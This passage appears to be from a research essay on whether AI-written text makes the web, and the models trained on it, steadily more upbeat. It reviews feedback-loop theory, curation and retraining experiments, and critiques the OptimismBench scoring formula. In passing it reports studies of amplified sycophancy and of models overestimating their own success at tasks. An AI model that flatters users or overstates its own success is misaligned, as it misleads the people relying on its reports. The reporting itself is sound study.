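One estimate of *d* is 0.36, the gap in average positive score that Dolezal and colleagues found between AI pages and other pages. This is probably too high, because some of that gap reflects the kinds of page that AI writes. At this value, with an AI share of 24 percent, the corpus's average score rises by 0.09 in the first generation and 0.02 in the second, and settles 0.11 above that of human text. With a share of 50 percent, it rises by 0.18, 0.09 and 0.045 in the first three generations, and settles 0.36 above that of human text.

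Each round of training raises positive tone by less than the one before because human text in the corpus dilutes the effect. Tone could keep rising without limit only if the corpus contained no human text.

Developers might instead tune every model to the same fixed tone, *a*, whatever its corpus sounded like. The corpus average is then (1 − *f*) × *h* + *f* × *a*. It shifts once and stays there, because the next model's tuning cancels whatever cheerfulness it inherited. There are also cases in between, in which tuning cancels only part of the inherited tone. If *a* is 0.36 above human text, the eventual rises are:

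| AI share of corpus | Tuning cancels all inherited tone | Tuning cancels half | Tuning cancels none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 24% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 35% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Whether tone accumulates depends on whether tuning shifts a model's tone by a fixed amount or brings it to a fixed level. At today's estimated share of AI text, the difference is small, 0.11 compared with 0.09. It becomes large only when AI text makes up half or more of a corpus.

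Post-training could either preserve or erase a difference in tone between base models. The reward formula described earlier reweights what a model already writes, so a more cheerful starting point gives a more cheerful result. But developers also train on example answers that have their own tone, and they can test and adjust a model until it has the tone they want. Soligo and colleagues' study of distress shows that post-training can set a model's emotional tone, but their base models started out much alike, so the study can't show whether post-training erases an existing difference. A direct test would apply the same post-training to two base models whose training corpora differed only in tone, then measure how much of the difference remained.

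The version in which tuning adds a constant amount also fails near the top of the scale. Human pages averaged 0.34, so with a 50 percent AI share the formula gives AI text a score of 1.06, above the maximum of 1. If tuning instead multiplies the odds of upbeat text, as the reward formula implies, the corpus settles about 0.27 above human text rather than 0.36. At a 24 percent share, the correction makes little difference.

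A rising AI share could easily be mistaken for accumulation. Suppose that every model writes in the same tone but the AI share of the corpus goes from 10 to 24 to 35 percent. The corpus still becomes more upbeat each time, by the amounts in the table's second column. To detect accumulation, researchers would need to check whether AI text itself becomes more upbeat from one model generation to the next, compared with human text of the same kind.

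### Keeping the old text

The finding that models avoid collapse when old data stays in the corpus doesn't fully apply to tone. If a corpus starts with one block of human text and each generation adds only an equal block of AI text, tone can still drift. When tuning makes each model's text more positive than its training corpus by an amount *d*, the corpus is 0.5 × *d* above human text after one generation, 1.1 × *d* after three and 2 × *d* after ten. It keeps rising, more and more slowly, until it nears the top of the scale. These shifts are all in the same direction, so they can't cancel out as the random errors in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments partly can.

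Fresh human text restores the limit. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) proved this for any measurable bias. In their set-up, people add *m* new items each round, the latest model adds *k*, and everything stays in the training data. If a model's output never differs from its training data by more than δ on the quantity in question, it never differs from human data by more than:

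δ × (*m* + *k*) ÷ *m*

This limit is 1.32 × δ when AI supplies 24 percent of the new items and 2 × δ when it supplies 50 percent. The simple model above reaches the same limit, with *d* in place of δ. Its AI text ends up *d* ÷ (1 − *f*) above human text, or 0.47 when the AI share is 24 percent.

The size of δ depends partly on how a model chooses its output. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of women in hospitals, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A program that always picks the most likely label will call them all nurses, so the next training set will contain too many nurses. A program that labels a random two thirds "nurse" and the rest "doctor" will mislabel more individual photographs but keep the overall proportions right.

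Taori and Hashimoto tested this on text by repeatedly retraining GPT-2, an early language model, to complete sentences, many of them offensive. The model wrote four fifths of the new text in each round. When it sampled words at random from the likelier options, 14.5 percent of completions were toxic both at the start and after 13 rounds. When it searched for the likeliest continuation, the share fell to 11.5 percent. The average number of quotation marks per completion changed much more, rising from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with the search. The second increase was larger than the theorem allowed, which Taori and Hashimoto attribute to the fact that such a search isn't guaranteed to keep δ small.

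Chatbots normally sample their words, which ought to help. But preference tuning can exaggerate a mild preference, as in the earlier example of happy endings, and faithful sampling from the tuned model would reproduce that exaggeration.

### When people choose which outputs to publish

Besides tuning, people's choices about what to publish could shift the tone of later models. People often ask a model for several versions and publish the one they like best. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the next model learns only from the chosen outputs. In each round, a model produces *K* outputs and a person picks one, with better-liked outputs more likely to be picked. They proved that the average reward, a score for how much people like the output, keeps rising towards the highest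 level the first model could reach. The variance of the reward falls to zero, so in the end only the best-liked kind of output is left.

Suppose that half of a model's outputs are upbeat and the rest are neutral, and that people see two outputs at a time and publish one. When the pair is mixed, they pick the upbeat output 60 percent of the time. Half of all pairs are mixed, so 55 percent of published text is upbeat. If the next model matches that share and the process repeats, the share rises to 60 percent, then 65 percent, and reaches 89 percent after ten rounds. Growth slows as mixed pairs become rarer. When 90 percent of outputs are upbeat, only 18 percent of pairs are mixed.

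Repeatedly choosing among a model's outputs and training the next model on the chosen ones has the same effect as preference tuning, although nobody has trained a model on preferences. Ferbach and colleagues showed that when *K*, the number of outputs compared in each choice, is very large, *t* rounds of choosing are equivalent to tuning the first model once with β = 1/*t*. Ten rounds correspond to a β of 0.1, at which even a very slight preference produces a strong tendency in the model's output.

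Including human text in every corpus changes the result substantially. If three quarters of each corpus is the same human text, half of it upbeat, the upbeat share in the example settles near 52 percent. If half of each corpus is human text, it settles near 55 percent. Ferbach and colleagues proved more generally that the average reward still ends up higher than it started, but the model stays within a fixed distance of the human data. Their guarantee applies only if the chosen outputs make up less than 1/*K* of the corpus, where *K* is the number of versions people choose among. With four versions, the limit is 25 percent, just above the 24 percent estimate for the web. Above that limit, the theorem neither guarantees stability nor predicts collapse.

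Repeated training could make text more positive even if people don't prefer cheerfulness. In one experiment, Ferbach and colleagues kept the generated images that a classifier was most confident about, whatever they showed. Over ten rounds, the mix of subjects, such as planes, cats and frogs, became steadily more uneven because the classifier was more confident about some subjects than others. Similarly, publishers might choose the clearest of several drafts, and the clearest might happen to be slightly more upbeat.

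### When preferences differ

Developers also select text when they filter a corpus. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) analysed a loop in which a developer selects text for training and the public then selects from the model's output. Variety disappears quickly if both have the same favourites, and if their favourites partly overlap, only the overlap survives. For example, if a developer favoured polite text and the public favoured cheerful text, the loop would leave only text that is both, which would exclude a blunt but funny complaint.

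If the developer and the public have no favourites in common, the developer's preference determines the outcome, and the public only chooses among the developer's favourites. This result follows partly from the assumption that each new model exactly matches what the developer kept. The analysis also assumes that the original human data shrinks to a negligible share of the total.

People differ in taste. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, analysed two groups that take turns at random to choose outputs, each with its own favourite kind. They proved that both kinds can survive even without human text, roughly in proportion to how often each group chooses. This result requires the groups' tastes to differ sharply and each person to have many outputs to choose from.

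The second condition matters because the share of sober text depends on how many drafts publishers choose from. Suppose that 70 percent of publishers always pick upbeat text when they can and 30 percent always pick sober text when they can. With a very large number of drafts, the sober group nearly always finds a sober one, and sober text settles at about 30 percent. With four drafts, it settles at about 12 percent. With only two, both drafts are often upbeat and the sober group has to take one, so sober text eventually disappears. Since few people ask a chatbot for dozens of versions of a blog post, a minority's preference for sober text may protect it less than the theorem suggests.

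### When preferences change with exposure

People may also come to like what they see most often. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let people's preferences move a little towards the model's typical output after each round. Without human data, whichever kind of output has a big enough early lead takes over completely. In a test with image models, an initial preference for planes raised their share from about 10 percent to over 95 percent in 20 rounds, while an initial preference for cats led cats to take over. The researchers also work through an example in which most people prefer casual prose, and poetic and technical styles disappear.

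With enough human data, the system ends in the same place wherever it starts. In the image test, training on 90 percent real images kept the mix of subjects nearly even. The proof can require a much larger human share. If people have almost no preferences, it applies only when model output makes up less than one sixth of each training set. If they pick their favourite over its exact opposite 88 percent of the time, the limit is 0.3 percent. The web's estimated share of 24 percent is above both limits. The web could still be stable, because the proof uses worst-case figures and Wei, Xie and colleagues expect larger shares to work in practice.

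The more doubtful assumption is that exposure makes people like a style more, since it could also make them tire of it. Most of the Americans in Dolezal and colleagues' survey agreed with the complaint that online writing feels increasingly "artificially cheerful". If repeated exposure irritates people, they would start to choose plainer drafts, and the loop would correct itself.

### When several models share the web

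The web contains text by many models, and each can learn from the others' text. The simple model of tone extends easily to this case. Suppose that AI text makes up 24 percent of every corpus, and that half of it comes from a model whose tuning adds 0.36 and half from one whose tuning adds nothing. The corpus then settles 0.06 above human text, about half the rise it would show if all the AI text came from the first model. The second model also ends up 0.06 more upbeat than human text, even though its own tuning did not raise its tone.

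In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) analysed much larger networks, in which each model has its own human data and also learns from some of the other models. They found a similar smoothing effect, with shared text making the models more alike. Whether the whole network is stable depends on how strongly outside text affects each model and on the loops that carry a model's influence back to it.

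Interaction between models can even reverse the effect of people's choices. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) gives an example with one model that writes captions and another that makes images. Adding more captions that people like eventually makes the captions worse by those people's own standard, because the captions change the images, which in turn change the captions.

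A reversal looks less likely for tone alone. The example relies on two features that affect each other, whereas upbeat text from one model should make the next model's text more upbeat. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, if there is enough real data for the system to settle, how far it ends up from a system trained only on real data grows at most in proportion to the share of model output.

### Assumptions that the web breaks

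None of these theories describes the web accurately. Their main simplifications don't all err in the same direction:

| Assumption | What happens on the web | Likely effect on tone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI share is constant | It has been rising | The limit keeps moving up |
| Human text never changes | People pick up habits from AI text | More upbeat than predicted |
| Someone chose each text over other versions | Some sites publish AI text in bulk | Less effect from people's choices |
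| Models train on everything published | Developers filter pages and choose dates | Could go either way |
| The same push acts on every generation | Developers change their tuning | Could stop or reverse the growth |

Human text limits the growth in positive tone, so the limit depends on Taori and Hashimoto's assumption that people keep producing the same kind of data. If people's own writing instead picked up a fifth of any rise in the corpus's positive tone, the limit would go from 0.11 to 0.14, given a 24 percent AI share and a *d* of 0.36. If people copied the whole rise, there would be no limit below the top of the scale.

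Choosing among versions probably matters less for web text than for image sites, where users normally pick one of four pictures. The owner of the advertising account linked to over 290,000 posts on subjects such as eggs is very unlikely to compare drafts. Search engines and readers still affect which of those posts succeed, but a crawler can also collect the ones that fail.

Quality filters and the dates of the pages in a corpus can change the result more than any refinement to the theory. If AI text makes up 2 percent of the corpus, as it might in one drawn evenly from 2013 to 2024, the limit is 0.007. If a developer instead uses recent pages and a quality filter raises the AI share from 24 to 31 percent, the limit is 0.16.

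The assumption that developers add the same amount of cheerfulness in each generation is perhaps the hardest to defend over many generations, because developers can notice their models' tone. If they all stopped adding cheerfulness, the excess in each new corpus in the simple model would be the previous excess multiplied by the AI-written share of the text. With a share of 24 percent, a rise of 0.11 would shrink to 0.03 after one generation and to less than 0.01 after two. The real decline would be slower because the old cheerful pages would still be online.

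## What happens when models rewrite or retrain on model text?

Researchers have used two kinds of experiment to test the effects of repeatedly using AI text. In a chain, each model rewrites the previous model's text, and the models don't change. In a loop, researchers train a model on an earlier model's text, then use its output to train the next one. Chains show what happens to text as models keep rewriting it, but only loops can show whether later models become more upbeat.

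### Chains: passing text from model to model

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran the main chain experiment on tone, reported in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They started with 20 human texts that varied widely in tone, rudeness, difficulty and length. A model was told to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it for a new text, or continue it. Its output became the input for a fresh copy of the same model, and so on for 50 steps. They used six models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B, and ran each combination of text, instruction and model five times, for a total of 1,800 chains.

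The instruction to rephrase mostly preserved the original spread of sentiment scores, so gloomy texts tended to stay gloomy. The two freer instructions changed the scores more and made the text more positive. Toxicity, a classifier's estimate of how likely a text is to be rude or disrespectful, quickly fell almost to zero. This fits the earlier finding that AI text is more reliably inoffensive than cheerful.

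Perez and colleagues also estimated the score towards which each kind of chain moves, which they call an attractor. They fitted a straight line that predicts a text's score after 50 steps from its score at the start:

final score = *I* + *s* × initial score

If the final text then starts another chain, and so on, the score settles at:

attractor = *I* ÷ (1 − *s*)

The strength of the pull is 1 − *s*. It is 1 if every text ends up with the same score and 0 if the original differences between texts' scores stay the same. For example, if *I* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.4, the strength is 0.6 and the attractor is at 0.5. A text that starts at −0.5 rises to 0.1, and one that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.66, so both move towards the attractor.

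The instruction to "continue" a text produced the strongest attractors, followed by "take inspiration" and then "rephrase". Attractors were stronger for toxicity than for positivity. Llama 3 8B's attractor was less positive than those of four of the other five models, so the models do not all converge on the same tone.

The straight line probably fits the two Llama models poorly, because their positivity scores split into two clusters and the estimated attractor could fall between them, at a score few texts have. Length may also distort the results. The sentiment program was a version of VADER, which adds up the ratings of all the words, so a long text can easily score near one end of the scale. GPT-4o mini and Mixtral made texts longer, which could have raised their scores without making any sentence more positive.

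Perez and colleagues found some evidence against preference tuning as the cause of the upbeat tone. They compared base and tuned versions of Mixtral and Llama 3 70B, and tuning did not clearly change the level of positivity that text moves toward when a model rewrites it repeatedly. This evidence is fairly weak, because it comes from two models and base models don't reliably follow instructions such as "rephrase".

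A more recent chain experiment suggests that models tone down emotion more than they make it positive. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, had Gemini 3.0 Flash pass on "the important parts" of a text 100 times, in 100 separate runs. Texts that began with different levels of emotion converged on a subdued tone, and morally charged negative emotions faded the most. Losing negative emotion can raise average valence without making any text more cheerful. But asking for the important parts may have made the model more likely to drop the emotional ones.

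Ghafouri and Ferrara also tracked 26 details in a news article, such as names, figures and quotes. On average, 8.8 survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar levelling off. When models always choose the most likely next word, repeated paraphrasing or translation typically ends in a text that no longer changes or a cycle between a few versions.

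An older paper, *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2023), seems to point the other way. It found that an early ChatGPT model favoured negative and threatening content, as people do. The two findings may be compatible, because a model could keep a shark attack in a story but describe it more calmly. A sentiment score would combine the effects of what the model keeps and how it describes it.

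Few web pages go through 50 rewrites, so the first few rewrites matter most for the web. A press release that several news sites rewrite with AI is a more typical case.

### Loops: political lean

*Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest case of a bias growing through retraining. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote 1,518 articles, which became the only training data for the next generation, and so on for ten generations. A classifier labelled 46.8 percent of the original GPT-2's articles as right-leaning. The share rose to 53.7 percent after training on the balanced human articles, peaked at 67.6 percent in the sixth generation and then levelled off.

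Nobody rewarded the model for leaning right, so a bias can grow without preference tuning. The model always chose the most likely next word, which may have contributed because it can exaggerate a majority, as in the earlier example of nurses and doctors. But this can't be the whole explanation, since an earlier version of the study found that the bias grew with all three text-generation methods it tested.

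Keeping 10 percent of the human-written articles in each round controlled the bias when those articles were balanced, but not when they were all centrist.

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, used a more realistic set-up. In each of 20 generations, they fine-tuned a fresh base model with 1 to 2 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They drew the training posts from a pool that grew as they added AI text and new human text. With one set of tweets, quality and variety barely changed when AI wrote a sixteenth of the new posts. Quality and variety fell more when the AI share was an eighth or a quarter, and the declines stopped growing at about a half.

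The political-lean experiment used tweets by US senators in five different mixtures of left and right. The average lean weakened when the human tweets were strongly left-wing or strongly right-wing. It grew when they were moderately left-wing and switched sides when they were moderately right-wing. A single attractor slightly to the left of the moderately left-wing mixture would explain all these results. Extreme tweets also gradually gave way to neutral ones.

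If tone works the same way, retraining would make gloomy text more positive and very cheerful text less so. A pull towards mild politeness, which might explain the results of the rewriting studies, would produce the same pattern.

Kovač and colleagues ran 1,600 loops on 800 clusters of similar posts and articles and found that the size of the drift depended on the human text. Quality and variety fell more when the human text had a more varied vocabulary, and less when it was of higher quality. More positive human text was associated with a slightly smaller loss of quality overall, but the direction of the association differed between datasets, so this finding is not very informative.

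In training loops that mixed tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia, only three of the 21 statistically significant links between the human text and the later drift crossed from one source to another. A flood of upbeat product pages might therefore make a model's product descriptions more upbeat without changing its news articles much. However, these links concerned quality and variety, and nobody seems to have checked whether changes in tone also stay within a genre.

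### Loops: gender and occupation

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether retraining strengthens gender stereotypes. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions, then ran five rounds of training on model-written biographies. In one version, each round continued training the previous round's model. In the other, the previous model only supplied the text, and training restarted from an earlier model.

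They also varied how much of the text AI wrote. In some runs, the model completed biographies from their first 30 tokens, so it wrote about 52 percent of the text. In others, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human-written examples.

To measure bias, the researchers had each model choose between a person's real profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. They compared its accuracy for men and women in each profession and combined the 28 differences into one average gap, in percentage points:

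| Training | Before AI text | After 1 round | Highest | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued, 52% AI text | 13.2 | 15.8 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Continued, all AI text | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Restarted, 52% AI text | 13.2 | 17.5 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Restarted, all AI text | 13.2 | 16.4 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

When models were trained repeatedly on human biographies alone, the gap stayed between 11 and 13 points, which is good evidence that the AI text increased the bias. The evidence that the bias kept accumulating is weaker. In the restarted runs with 52 percent AI text, nearly all of the increase came in the first round, which looks more like a one-time shift. The gap in those runs also fell to 14.2 points in the third round before jumping back to 18.3, so small trends are hard to distinguish from noise.

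Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before a model shows other clear signs of damage, but their control runs complicate this conclusion. In the first row of the table, scores on a general-knowledge test fell from 42 to 32 percent, but they also fell to 35 percent with human text alone, so much of the damage came from repeated training on a narrow set of biographies. In the second row, the score ended at about 25 percent, the same as guessing, so the smaller gap at the end may only mean that the model had stopped working properly.

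### Loops: traits close to tone

Researchers did not track valence from one generation to the next in any of these loops. The closest evidence comes from *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers gave models exaggerated traits and tested whether retraining strengthened them. The traits included "bliss" (a mystical, gushing tone), "lucky" (superstitious optimism), hopelessness and sycophancy. GPT-4o mini scored each model's replies for the trait from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a rise of at least 15 points in the fourth cycle or later as amplification.

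When each new model started from the same original and learned only to imitate its predecessor's text, the traits mostly persisted or faded. In the version closest to base training, where base models learned from free-form documents, traits grew in only 12 of 270 runs. Most cases of growth were also fragile. In one chatbot experiment, the lucky trait grew when the first model learned it from 24 examples but nearly vanished when there were 26. Ten repeats of the 24-example run with new random seeds showed no such growth. With more data, the bliss trait stayed roughly level, in some runs for 20 cycles.

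Preference tuning gave a different result. Roe and colleagues used DPO, with the newest model's replies as preferred and the original model's as rejected. When each cycle continued from the previous model, bliss and lucky kept growing, in some runs until they reached an extreme. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared.

These results fit the simple model of tone described earlier, in which tone accumulates only if each push acts on an already shifted model. But Roe and colleagues supplied the push themselves by always preferring the newer model, so the experiment shows what would happen if users consistently favoured a trait, not that they do. It's also more relevant to a company that keeps updating one chatbot than to models that learn from the web. The researchers do say that such companies should monitor exaggerated positivity.

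Amplification would be easier to notice because it often damaged the text. One lucky model eventually produced little except luck-related emojis. Continued preference tuning did less damage. Replies stayed mostly coherent, but their sentences became very short.

### How far the results apply to tone

The findings on political lean are more relevant to tone than those on gender because political lean, like valence, is an average position on a scale. The gender gap measures how strongly a model links two things, and that link could grow without changing the model's tone.

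The political results don't show which way tone would move, because the direction depended on the model. GPT-2 moved right, while the newer models moved towards the centre. A loop of base models might even become gloomier, since the OLMo base model put so much conflict into its stories. Most loop experiments leave out post-training, the step most likely to add cheerfulness.

They also differ from real model development in other ways:

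| Study | Parameters | Most rounds on AI text | AI share of new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 0.1 billion | 10 | Usually 100% |
| Kovač and colleagues | 1–2 billion | 19 | 6% and up |
| Proskurina and colleagues | 0.5 billion | 5 | 52% or 100% |
| Roe and colleagues | 1–70 billion | 20 | 100% |

Training on high shares of AI text and on one narrow kind of text probably exaggerates the effect, since the estimated AI share of the web is 24 percent and web text is more varied. Using a single model family, as Wang's and Proskurina's teams did, may also exaggerate it, because different models' biases can partly cancel out on the real web. Leaving out repeated preference tuning tends to understate the effect.

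All four teams fine-tuned an existing model, and the effect of that choice is harder to judge. Because the model had already been trained on billions of human-written pages, fine-tuning could hide a shift that would appear in a model trained only on the altered corpus. But a few thousand examples at the end of training can also change a model's style more than the same examples scattered through a huge corpus.

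### The missing experiment

The direct test of post-training suggested earlier would start by training the same base model from scratch on three corpora. For two of them, researchers could add 24 percent AI text to human web pages, using an upbeat version in one and a version matched to the tone of human text of the same kind in the other. Both versions should contain the same facts and have the same length and mix of genres. Human raters would need to check this, because a model asked to sound upbeat might also leave out bad news. The third corpus, with only human text, would show whether AI text has effects unrelated to its tone.

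All the models would then get the same post-training. The researchers would measure the valence of the models' writing before post-training, after supervised fine-tuning and after preference tuning, in genres from obituaries to adverts. Suppose the upbeat AI text scores 0.36 higher than the matched text, so the two corpora differ by 0.09. If the base models' writing also differs by 0.09 but the tuned models' differs by only 0.02, post-training has removed more than three quarters of the inherited difference.

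A test for accumulation would have each tuned model write the AI text for the next corpus. In the simple model, if tuning always adds 0.36 to the tone of the corpus, AI text would score 0.36 above human text in the first generation, 0.45 above in the second and 0.47 above in the third. If tuning instead brings every model to the same fixed tone, the gap would stay at 0.36. A second set of runs with 50 percent AI text would make the two cases easier to tell apart, because the gap in the first case would grow from 0.36 to 0.54 and then 0.63.

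Measuring a gap of 0.09 would be easy. If individual texts have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of 10,000 texts has a standard error of 0.005. The larger problem is that two models trained on the same corpus may differ in tone by chance, so each corpus would need several training runs. That is expensive, but small models would be enough for a first test. Researchers have already trained models from scratch on corpora that differ in how they portray AI systems.

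Testing the first generation might be enough to rule out a cumulative effect. If the tuned models wrote equally upbeat text whichever corpus they had learned from, later generations would have no inherited difference to amplify.

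## Do upbeat models misjudge probabilities?

Language models often misjudge probabilities, but there is little evidence that they overestimate the chance of good outcomes in particular. The benchmark presented as the most direct measure of optimism mostly measures something else. Tests against real events show that some older models overestimated how likely events were, whether good or bad, and that models overestimate their own success at tasks.

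### Calibration and cheerful wording

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen, and it doesn't depend on tone. If a model gives each of 100 building projects an 80 percent chance of finishing on time and only 60 do, its forecasts were 20 points too high, whether their tone was gushing or flat.

Even words meant to express a probability can be a poor guide to its actual value. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how well models' descriptions of a risk matched its actual likelihood. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 and two Qwen3 models scored 0.78 and 0.70, but the other models were generally miscalibrated.

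*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of forecasting error. The first is giving probabilities that are too extreme, so that 90 percent forecasts come true 75 percent of the time and 10 percent forecasts come true 25 percent of the time. The second is giving probabilities that are too high, so that 60 percent forecasts come true 50 percent of the time and 30 percent forecasts come true 20 percent of the time.

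Predicting too much isn't the same as optimism. A forecast that is too high is optimistic if the question is whether a drug will win approval, and pessimistic if the question is whether a bank will fail. To tell the two apart, let *G* be the average error (forecast minus outcome) on questions where "yes" is good news, and *B* the average error where "yes" is bad news. Then:

lean towards "yes" = (*G* + *B*) ÷ 2

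lean towards good news = (*G* − *B*) ÷ 2

Suppose a model's forecasts are 12 points too high for good events and 8 points too high for bad ones. The model has a 10-point bias towards predicting that any event will happen, but only a 2-point bias towards good news, which raises its forecasts for good events and lowers them for bad ones.

### What OptimismBench measures

*OptimismBench*, from July 2026, describes 60 invented situations, such as a student preparing for an exam. It asks a model for the probability of success and, in a separate question, for the probability of failure. The researchers tested 16 models from eight developers and scored each one like this:

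score = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

A model counts as optimistic if its average score is above zero. Fourteen of the sixteen models were optimistic, with scores from +4.2 to +16.6. The other two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), were classed as pessimistic. When a scenario stated the probability, the models repeated it and scored zero.

The score does not detect optimism, because any forecaster whose two answers add up to 100 scores zero. A model that answers 80 for success and 20 for failure scores zero even if the real chance of success is 40 percent. A model that answers 60 and 60 scores +20, although it favours neither outcome. Suppose the true chance of success is *p*, optimism adds *g* points to it, and the model also adds *b* points to whichever outcome the question mentions. Its answers are *p* + *g* + *b* for success and 100 − *p* − *g* + *b* for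 failure. Adding them cancels *g*, so the score is 2 × *b*.

The researchers published the two halves of the score for six models, as distances from 50. Converted back into average probabilities, they look like this (the scores differ slightly from the sums because of rounding):

| Model | Success | Failure | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | Optimistic |
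| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | Optimistic |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | Optimistic |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | Optimistic |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | Optimistic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | Pessimistic |

The researchers acknowledge that GPT-5.4-mini inflated the probabilities of both success and failure, and that this isn't really optimism. Three of the other "optimistic" models rated failure as more likely than success. Gemini Pro 3.1 favoured failure by 7.5 points, more than the "pessimistic" Sonnet did. This doesn't mean Gemini is pessimistic either, since the students and shopkeepers are invented and nobody knows how often they would succeed.

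A bias towards answering "yes" or "no" would explain the scores at least as well. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". Its questions asked for a yes or no rather than a probability, but the same bias would give some models positive scores and others negative ones.

The sign of the score also changed with the question. In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, the researchers asked how significant the opportunities and the risks were, and every model scored between +16 and +42. When they asked how strongly the model would recommend acting and not acting, six of the seven scored between −13 and −70. They conclude that the bias depends on the framing. I would put it down to the formula. — 

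Neither pair of answers has to add up to 100, because an opportunity and a risk can both be significant, and a cautious adviser can give low ratings to both options. Llama 3.3 70B scored −69.6 on recommendations because its two average ratings added up to only about 30 out of a possible 200.

Some of the findings hold despite this criticism. Most of the models gave probabilities of success and failure that don't add up to 100 percent, and the size of the mismatch is stable for each model. Across six languages, scores had a standard deviation of 7.2 points between models but only 1.5 points between languages. The mismatch could also mislead users, who probably ask about success more often than failure. Someone who asked GPT-5.4-mini only about success would be given a 57.3 percent chance on average, while its answers about failure imply a 44.2 percent chance of success.

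Post-training clearly affects the score too. From base model to tuned chat version, the score rose by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama pairs and fell by 6 to 16 points in all five Qwen pairs. Tuning brought the answers closer to adding up in four of the nine pairs and moved them further away in five. The comparison is less reliable for two of the Llama pairs, whose base models gave usable answers only about 60 percent of the time.

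The base models also differed a lot. Scores in the Qwen3 family ranged from −12.4 for the 1.7-billion-parameter base model to +16.1 for the 14-billion-parameter one. If those models learned from much the same text, as models in one family usually do, the tone of that text can't explain the difference.

### Forecasts of real events

Real outcomes allow a better test. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, to three older models. On average, the probability of "yes" was too high by 7.1 points for Claude Sonnet, 11.8 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Metaculus found the same tendency among the bots in its 2024 tournament, according to Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?*

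This lean towards "yes" may not hold for other questions. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), GPT-4o leaned towards "no" on questions about science, while GPT-5.4 leaned slightly towards "yes".

Spiro suspects that the models' errors come from human writing. Across five subject areas, the errors in human forecasts made before ChatGPT's release had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' errors, but five subjects are too few to be conclusive (p = 0.053). Spiro also found that the three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77 with one another. Some of that correlation arises because every model's error is measured against the same outcomes. For example, two forecasters who answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

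Existing forecasting questions could easily be sorted into good news and bad news. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 prompts on four models, using questions that included whether X would declare bankruptcy and whether a new vaccine would appear. The study did not sort its questions this way, and nobody else seems to have published *G* and *B* for a recent model.

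The best evidence of a real bias towards good news comes from an older paper, *The Futures Too Bright* (Liu and Kirshner, 2024), which found that GPT-4 was too optimistic about what would happen to individual people. The bias shrank when Liu and Kirshner presented the same data as being about something other than people. They trace part of it to the model's ability to build a positive story from descriptive details, which is close to what people fear from an upbeat model.

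Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025) examined the mechanism more directly in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*. They had a tuned Gemma 2 model label news alerts as good or bad for a company's share price, then turned up or down an internal feature that responds to expressions of positive sentiment and appreciation. The model labelled 67.6 percent of alerts positive with the feature unchanged, 77.4 percent with it turned up and 58.4 percent with it turned down. In this model, at least, a feature closely tied to cheerful wording also makes predictions more positive.

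It is less clear whether the model was too optimistic to begin with. Chen and colleagues report that turning the feature down raised a trading strategy's return relative to its risk from 4.24 to 4.51. But their averages imply that the alerts that switched from positive to negative came with an average gain of about 0.3 percent, so the original positive labels were right on average. Before the change, 67.6 percent of alerts were positive, with an average gain of 0.95 percent. Afterward, 58.4 percent were positive, with an average gain of 1.05 percent. Multiplying the proportion of positive alerts by their average gain gives 0.64 before the change and 0.61 after it. Dividing the difference of 0.03 by the 9.2 percent of alerts that switched gives the gain of about 0.3 percent.

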